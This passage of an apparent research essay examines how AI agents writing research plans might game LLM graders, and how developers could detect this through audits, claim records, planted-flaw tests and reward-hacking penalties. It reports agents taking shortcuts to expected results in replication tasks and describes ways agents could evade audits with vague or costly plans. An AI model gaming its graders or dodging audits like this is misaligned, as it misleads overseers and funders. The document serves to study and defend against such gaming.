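Automated grading has begun to affect people's proposals as well. In a UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity research, AI rejected half of the applications before any human saw them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). After a backlash, CRANE, the body responsible for the call, said it would reassess all the applications (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026). If such screening became common, applicants could use a similar model to choose among their drafts, and human proposals and agent proposals would become more alike.

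### Blind spots that proposer and grader share

A grader has the most trouble catching a plan's errors when it would have made them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had language models judge other models' answers to questions with known solutions. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had reached the same answers. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider or family.

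Goel and colleagues trained a model with a copy of the same model as its grader. If the model were wrong about whether a dataset contained a certain field, the grader would probably be wrong in the same way. Human reviewers often share assumptions with applicants from their own discipline, but not as many as a model shares with its copy.

Using several graders from different companies helps, but less than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, which made the ten about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the more accurate frontier models, including those from different providers.

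Even a different kind of automated judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one specialised decision model. The problem may also grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy.

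Shared errors also determine how much an agent gains by scoring its plans privately. Suppose an agent uses its own grader to pick the best of 100 plans, then submits it to a funder with a different grader, and both graders are as noisy as in the earlier example. If the graders' errors are unrelated, the plan will beat the average plan by 1.77 units both on the funder's score and in worth. If the errors are identical, it will lead by 3.55 units on the funder's score but still only 1.77 in worth. With a correlation of 0.21, its lead on the funder's score would be about 2.14 units, a fairly small overstatement. Private selection is therefore most misleading when the proposer and funder use the same model.

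### Why agents might game less than people

Agents could plausibly be more honest than human applicants. The human standard is not especially high, judging by what grant applicants admitted in the Flemish survey. A scientist may worry that admitting her assumed effect is a guess could lose her the grant and then her job. An agent has no such worry, and in the two case studies of open-ended AI research, the agents gave up marketable claims in favour of negative results.

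Agents are also easier to observe and correct than human applicants. A developer can log every draft, including those the agent discarded, while nobody sees the versions a human applicant deleted. If a rubric encourages exaggeration, the developer can rewrite it, retrain the model and compare the new plans with the old ones for the same goals. Funders trying to change scientists' behavior have to wait years and can rarely run such a controlled comparison.

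But an agent without a career also has no reputation to protect, and the logs are useful only if someone examines them. Further training will tend to weaken an instruction to be honest if it rewards confident claims about statistical power more than admissions of uncertainty. No study seems to have compared how often people and agents game the same plan score, so it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

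## How could gaming of plan scores be detected?

Developers can detect gaming most directly with execution audits. Sixty audits without a failure would show that few plans are unworkable, but developers would need many more to tell whether scores still predict outcomes. Tests that use only the text require far fewer resources, and such tests have shown that language-model reviewers often overlook serious flaws. All of these tests are poor at catching trivial hypotheses, because a trivial study is easy to complete and its prediction comes true.

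### Carrying out a random sample of plans

Developers can check for gaming by auditing a random sample of all the agent's plans, including those with low scores, at intervals during training. Someone carries out each sampled plan as written, without fixing its flaws, and records whether it worked and what it yielded. If scores keep rising while the audited outcomes do not improve, the model is probably exploiting the grader.

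Suppose 60 audited plans all turn out to be workable. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.049$$

The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the plans are unworkable. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 audits without a failure. Either limit applies only to plans from the stage of training the developer sampled.

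Measuring how well scores predict outcomes is harder. With 60 audits, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation from 0.05 to 0.51. If the true correlation fell from 0.5 to 0.2 between two stages of training, 60 audits at each stage would detect the fall less than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 135 audits at each stage.

Comparing plans that have the same score but come from different stages of training is more informative than tracking the correlation between scores and outcomes. If plans scoring 0.8 worked 70% of the time at first and 50% of the time later, scores have become inflated. A lower correlation does not prove gaming, because training may make scores more alike, which lowers the correlation even if the grader is as accurate as before.

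Random sampling matters for the same reason. In the paper on golden tickets, Wang cites a study of 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants in which review rankings were barely better than chance at predicting which grants would lead to a top-decile paper. But all of these applications had won funding, so the study could not show whether reviewers had been right to reject other applications.

The time and compute an audit needs depend on the field. Participants in the ideation–execution experiment spent 103 hours per project on average, so 60 such audits would take one person about three years. The small experiments in Kanke's study were limited to 45 minutes on one GPU each, so 60 of them would need at most 45 GPU-hours. Even in computational research, *AIM* (2026) describes testing every plausible idea as generally infeasible. Audits of clinical trials would finish years too late to guide training.

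### How large must the penalty be?

An audit can also deter gaming if failing it carries a penalty. Suppose gaming raises a plan's score by $g$, the developer audits a share $a$ of plans, and a plan that fails loses $F$ points. Gaming stops paying on average when

$$F>\frac{g}{a}$$

If gaming raises a plan's score by 0.1 and 5% of plans are audited, the penalty must exceed 2 to deter gaming. That is twice the highest score a plan can earn in the experiment by Goel and colleagues.

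This assumes that audits catch every gamed plan and never fail an honest one. If a gamed plan fails an audit with probability $d$ and an honest one with probability $f$, the penalty must exceed $g/[a(d-f)]$. With $d$ at 50% and $f$ at 10%, the penalty must exceed 5 points.

GRPO, the training algorithm that Goel and colleagues used, can make the penalty ineffective. It divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so a plan that differs from seven equal ones ends up 2.6 standard deviations from the average, however large the difference. A gamed plan that leads the others by a single criterion would therefore gain 2.6 each time it escaped an audit and lose 2.6 each time it failed one. If 5% of plans were audited, it would gain far more than it lost, even with a penalty of 200. Leaving out the division solves this, but rare, large penalties then make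 training noisier.

Agents could also learn to avoid failing audits without writing better plans. They could write plans so vague that almost any study counts as carrying them out, or so expensive that auditors skip them. Auditors should therefore count the plans they cannot afford to run instead of replacing them with cheaper ones. A heavy penalty for failure would also favour very simple studies, much as the zero reward for failed runs did in the experiment by Si, Yang and colleagues.

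### Can agents do the audits?

Agents can make audits cheaper, but they sometimes take a shortcut to the expected result, which would let a bad plan pass. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 papers in machine learning and its scientific applications. In each task, an agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce the figure. The researchers trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct a coding agent based on GPT-5.5 in these tasks.

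Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the scientific tasks, which were new to it. All the agents did worse on more recent papers, perhaps because their training data contained less about those papers. This is a bad sign for audits, because training data contains nothing about a study that hasn't been run yet.

The shortcuts are a bigger worry. In one task, neural networks had to learn to generate a regular pulse, and training failed at first. GPT-5.5, working without Faraday, set the network's starting values to steer it towards the desired behaviour, then picked a saved version that showed the expected result. Another task tested whether an agent could learn skills in one setting and use them in another, but Claude supplied a ready-made library that already included the skills needed for the test. Faraday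 avoided both shortcuts, though Falck and colleagues were describing tasks on which its lead was especially large.

Someone also has to judge the quality of the audit. The researchers used GPT-5.5 for this, with a rubric for each task, and compared its rankings with those of human experts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.19, the experts' agreement with one another was 0.30, and the agreement between two runs of the judge was 0.66. The judge was consistent but not especially close to expert opinion. The researchers had deliberately picked hard-to-judge tasks, so agreement might be better on ordinary ones.

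An agent may also fail to complete a good plan. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the agent carrying out the ideas could not complete many promising ones, which added noise to the reward. If the agent fails mostly on complex plans, the reward becomes biased against them.

Overall success rates can hide a bias against complex ideas. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave language models the findings of an experiment in which over 90% of ideas ran successfully, but ideas produced after longer reasoning did so less often. Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that execution was no longer the problem. GPT-OSS-120B noticed the lower rate for complex ideas and recommended improving the agent that ran them.

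Suppose 90% of simple plans and 90% of complex plans are workable, but the auditing agent can complete only 95% of the workable simple plans and 60% of the workable complex ones. The audit will show success rates of about 86% and 54%, so the complex plans will look much worse than they are. To correct for this, the developer can mix published studies of similar complexity that are known to work into the set of plans being audited. If the agent completes 60% of the complex published studies, dividing 54% by 60% recovers the true rate of 90%. Human experts would still need to check some of the apparent successes for shortcuts.

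### Keeping a record of claims and outcomes

Plans usually contain claims that someone can check afterwards, such as the expected effect size, cost, duration and number of participants. A running record lists these claims next to the outcomes of every study that an agent proposed and someone started. Keeping this record requires few extra resources if the studies are going ahead anyway, but it can't help during training unless the developer also runs audits.

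The record is most useful for detecting overstated power. A single study with 44 people per group measures the effect with a standard error of about 0.22, so a result of 0.43 does not show that a forecast of 0.60 was unreasonable. Across 20 such studies, the standard error of the average falls to about 0.05, and an average gap of 0.17 becomes very hard to attribute to chance.

Counting how often an agent overestimates the effect also works. In the Dutch protocols that Jansen and colleagues studied, the target effect exceeded the observed effect 80% of the time. An agent that overestimated at this rate would have about an 80% chance of doing so in at least 15 of 20 studies, compared with 2% for an agent whose forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low.

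This works only if the claims are specific. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals with six required parts, including the measurement that would decide the question, the result that would support the hypothesis and the result that would refute it. Requiring the refuting result made proposals easier to check but not better. This format would make it harder for an agent to pass an audit by being vague, but the researchers did not carry out any of the proposals.

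The agent that wrote the plan should not fill in the record. Kanke cites studies in which agents were overconfident about their own success on coding tasks. The record should also include abandoned studies, or an agent could improve its average by giving up on those going badly.

An agent's record can show that too many of its predictions come true. If half of its hypotheses are true and its studies have 80% power, about 43% of its predictions should be confirmed. A rate of 95% would suggest that the agent proposes trivial hypotheses or already knows the results. Repeating the studies on new data would help distinguish the two, because trivial hypotheses would usually be confirmed again. In the earlier example of a laboratory that privately tested 20 hypotheses and reported the same data, only about 39% of the confirmations would replicate.

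Rewarding an agent for accurate claims would be risky, because it could improve its accuracy by choosing studies with predictable results, inflating its cost estimates or running the study before registering it. Funders can more safely use the agent's record to correct its next claim. If its studies typically cost twice its estimates, they can double the next estimate, at least until the agent learns to allow for the correction.

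### Planting flaws in good plans

A test that takes much less work is to damage a good plan on purpose and see whether its score falls. The tester might replace a real dataset with one that does not exist. Small changes in wording can also shift scores, so the tester makes a harmless edit of similar size to another copy of the original plan. Subtracting the damaged plan's score from the harmlessly edited plan's score estimates how much the grader penalizes the damage itself.

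The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026), which introduced 42 kinds of weakness into six real applications to the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Reviews by a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, caught 21.2% of the weaknesses. The reviews clearly identified 29% of the problems with funding, 21% with the timeline and 8% with the team's competence. They caught only 6% of the problems with clarity, perhaps because the model inferred what an unexplained abbreviation meant instead of flagging it.

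Reviewing each section separately worked better than reading the whole application at once. A panel of five simulated reviewers with different personalities used more compute but did no better than a single review. These results may not generalize, since they come from only six applications and one family of models, and newer models would probably do better.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested stronger models on machine learning experiments. They reconstructed proposals from published papers, then made a flawed version of each by changing about 2% of the text. A model saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one. It earned credit only if it chose correctly when shown the pair in both orders, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 43%.

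The researchers removed pairs that were easy for the models, and human validators considered only about 86% of the remaining pairs valid, so the scores probably understate what the models can do. But a grader used during training usually has to score one plan without a sound version to compare it with, which is harder.

The models tended to prefer flawed designs that seemed more specific, transparent or conventional, which shows how an agent might fool them. In one case, the flawed proposal disclosed that its image captions leaked some of the information the experiment was supposed to withhold. The model chose it anyway, judging an open admission better than an unspecified procedure. An agent trained with such a grader could learn that disclosing a serious flaw is as good as fixing it.

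Even a grader that can find flaws may not lower its score. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, edited 133 papers so that their results no longer supported their conclusions, and for comparison made harmless edits such as switching between British and American spelling. None of the automatic reviewers responded significantly more negatively to the faulty reasoning than to the harmless edits. The models included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, which are now old.

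*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found a similar problem with two older open models. Their average scores for conference papers stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, while human averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. The models found 12.1% of planted errors, and 22.2% when the instructions told them to check claims against the evidence. Earlier work cited in *FLAWS* (2025) also found that models were better at finding errors when asked to look for them than when asked for a general review. A grader of research plans should therefore probably check for fatal flaws in a separate step before awarding points.

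Current models respond to damage in a proposal when the rubric covers the damaged part. Wang and colleagues planted obvious defects in a proposal's grounding in the literature, its main measurement or the result that would refute its hypothesis. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the undamaged version in all 40 comparisons for each kind of defect. When the defects were subtler, it preferred the undamaged version less reliably, but still clearly more often than harmless edits could explain.

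Missing information is harder to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions. One removed a statement about preregistration and whether the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Litvak also reports that *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and that the best configuration found 71.6% of them.

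Finding an error cost about four cents with the best models in Litvak's study, so combining several graders is affordable. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that found more planted errors also made more comments overall. A grader that flags everything would do well on a planted-flaw test unless the tester also checked how it responded to sound plans.

A developer could adapt the test to three of the four human patterns. To plant overstated power, they could raise the assumed effect from 0.43 to 0.86 and cut the sample from 85 to 22 people per group. To plant a trivial hypothesis, they could replace an open question with one the field has already settled, and to plant an infeasible design, they could halve the timetable. They cannot plant PARKing, because a plan written after the results can be identical to one written before.

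A planted-flaw test shows which flaws an agent could include without being caught, but not whether the agent is including them. It covers only the flaws the tester thinks of, and if the same model plants the flaws and grades the plans, it may overlook the same kinds of flaws in both steps. The developer should repeat the test on plans from later in training, since the agent may have learned to write in a way that makes the same flaw harder to spot.

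### Searching for features that the grader wrongly rewards

A developer who does not know what to look for can search the high-scoring outputs for suspicious patterns. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automated this search during training. They trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing, using a reward model that predicted which responses people would prefer.

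Every five training steps, a separate language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could add one new penalty to a list. A second model then checked every response against the list, giving a reward of

$$r=r_{\text{RM}}-0.5\sum_j h_j$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The system dropped a penalty once no sampled response triggered it. The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty had a larger effect.

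| Quality on an outside benchmark | Reward model alone: best → final | With evolving penalties: best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

Without the penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while quality fell, and easily recognised habits spread. About 60% of the counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With the penalties, quality peaked higher and fell much less. GLM 5.2 also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the system that used GLM 5.2's penalties, but another judge, Kimi K3, also rated that system higher.

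Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the reward model by adding about 15,000 examples that taught it to reject these habits. The new version was no safer, as its scores still rose while quality fell, mostly because of different habits. This suggests that developers should keep looking for new problems after repairing a grader.

Nobody seems to have tried this method on research plans. A model reading many plans together could detect that they all use the same sentence about adequate statistical power, or that most propose the same kind of study. This method would probably have caught the model that kept proposing the same two simple ideas. It could not determine from the text whether a promised recruitment rate was realistic, and it would detect a habit only after the habit had begun to spread.

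Some common features are legitimate. A plan that names ten datasets may be padded or thorough. Audits can help settle this, because if plans with the feature score higher but work no better than plans without it, the grader is overvaluing it.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it was to write them with the rubric and without it. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns what the rubric asks for. With a weak grader, they stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' ratings peaked, even though the training scores kept rising. This comparison is an easy way to decide when to stop training, but it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out. Like held-out graders, neutral rewriting and leakage checks, it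 works only on text, so all of these methods need occasional audits to confirm that they measure the right thing.

### Making gaming pay less

Developers and funders can also reduce the reward for gaming, which leaves less to detect. For example, they could set a quality threshold and choose by lottery among the plans that pass, so that an agent gains nothing by polishing a plan beyond the threshold.

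Evidence from research funding suggests that fine differences between good scores often mean little. Wang cites an Australian study of 2,705 applications, in which only 9% would have won funding under every plausible set of reviewers. Of the 620 that did win, 59% would have lost under some of those sets. A US institute briefly had money for 165 grants below its usual cut-off, and their citation impact per dollar was not detectably different from that of 458 grants above it. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery after peer review in one scheme, and its applicants favour this by about two to one.

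The objection is that a lottery discards information. In Wang's own study of rejected conference papers, choosing by average score led to more citations than choosing at random. That lottery included all the rejected papers, so a minimum score for entry would have improved its results, but the study shows that scores can be informative even among weaker candidates.

In the earlier example, where worth and error have equal variances, the top-scoring plan of 100 is worth 1.77 units more than average, while a random choice from the top ten is worth only about 1.2 more. But if the grader mistakenly gives one plan in 100 ten extra points, the random choice is better, at about 1.1 units above average compared with about 0.8 for the top-scoring plan. Choosing at random from the top ten therefore gives some protection against the grader's worst errors.

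In a lottery, an agent that can write 100 passable plans has 100 chances to win, so funders would have to limit the number of entries. They would also need a threshold that some plans fail to meet, which may be difficult if AI-assisted writing lifts nearly every proposal above it.

In training, the equivalent is to give every plan above the threshold the same reward. If all eight plans for a goal pass, none has an advantage and training stops pushing the model towards more detail. But crossing the threshold becomes more valuable, which strengthens the incentive to game the score when a plan falls just short.

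The developer can also withhold a share $h$ of the reward until someone has carried out the plan. The reward becomes $(1-h)S+hY$, where $S$ is the plan score and $Y$ is a rating of the completed study. If gaming raises $S$ by 0.1 but lowers $Y$ by 0.3, it lowers the total reward once $h$ exceeds 25%. Executing only a random sample of plans and giving those results more weight saves money but makes the reward noisier.

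The choice of $Y$ matters more than the size of $h$. If $Y$ rewards completion, agents will prefer easy studies, and if it rewards positive results, they will go back to reporting selectively. $Y$ should reward studies that answer their question, whatever the answer. Evidence from research funding also suggests caution about judging outcomes too soon. Wang cites work suggesting that NIH reviewers penalise researchers who change direction between grants. Wang also cites a study that linked exceptional research to a funding scheme that tolerated failure over many years.

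### Which pattern is hardest to catch?

Safe or trivial hypotheses are the hardest kind of gaming to detect, because they look good in audits and records. The study finishes on time, the effect matches the claim and the prediction comes true. Independent forecasters could help by predicting the results beforehand. If they are nearly always confident and right, the agent's studies add very little knowledge. An agent could still pass this check with questions that are unpredictable but pointless, such as which of two identical training runs will score slightly higher, so someone also has to judge whether the question matters.

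PARKing is also hard to detect from the plan, but run logs can expose some of it. Repeating the study on new data limits the harm even when nobody detects the PARKing.

| Pattern | Execution audit | Record of claims and outcomes | Planted flaws | Search of high-scoring plans | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated power | Good, over many studies | Best test; about 20 studies may be enough | Shows whether the grader questions the assumed effect | Finds stock claims of adequate power | Strong |
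| Safe or trivial hypotheses | Poor; the study succeeds | Poor without independent forecasts | Shows whether the grader notices a settled question | Finds repeated ideas | Weakest |
| Polished but infeasible designs | Best test, if the executor is capable | Good for costs, delays and abandoned studies | Shows whether the grader notices impossible steps | Finds padding, but not false facts | Strong, but expensive |
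| Registration after the results | Exposes false results if the data are new | Reveals too many confirmed predictions | No use; the text can be identical | Little use | Moderate, with run logs |
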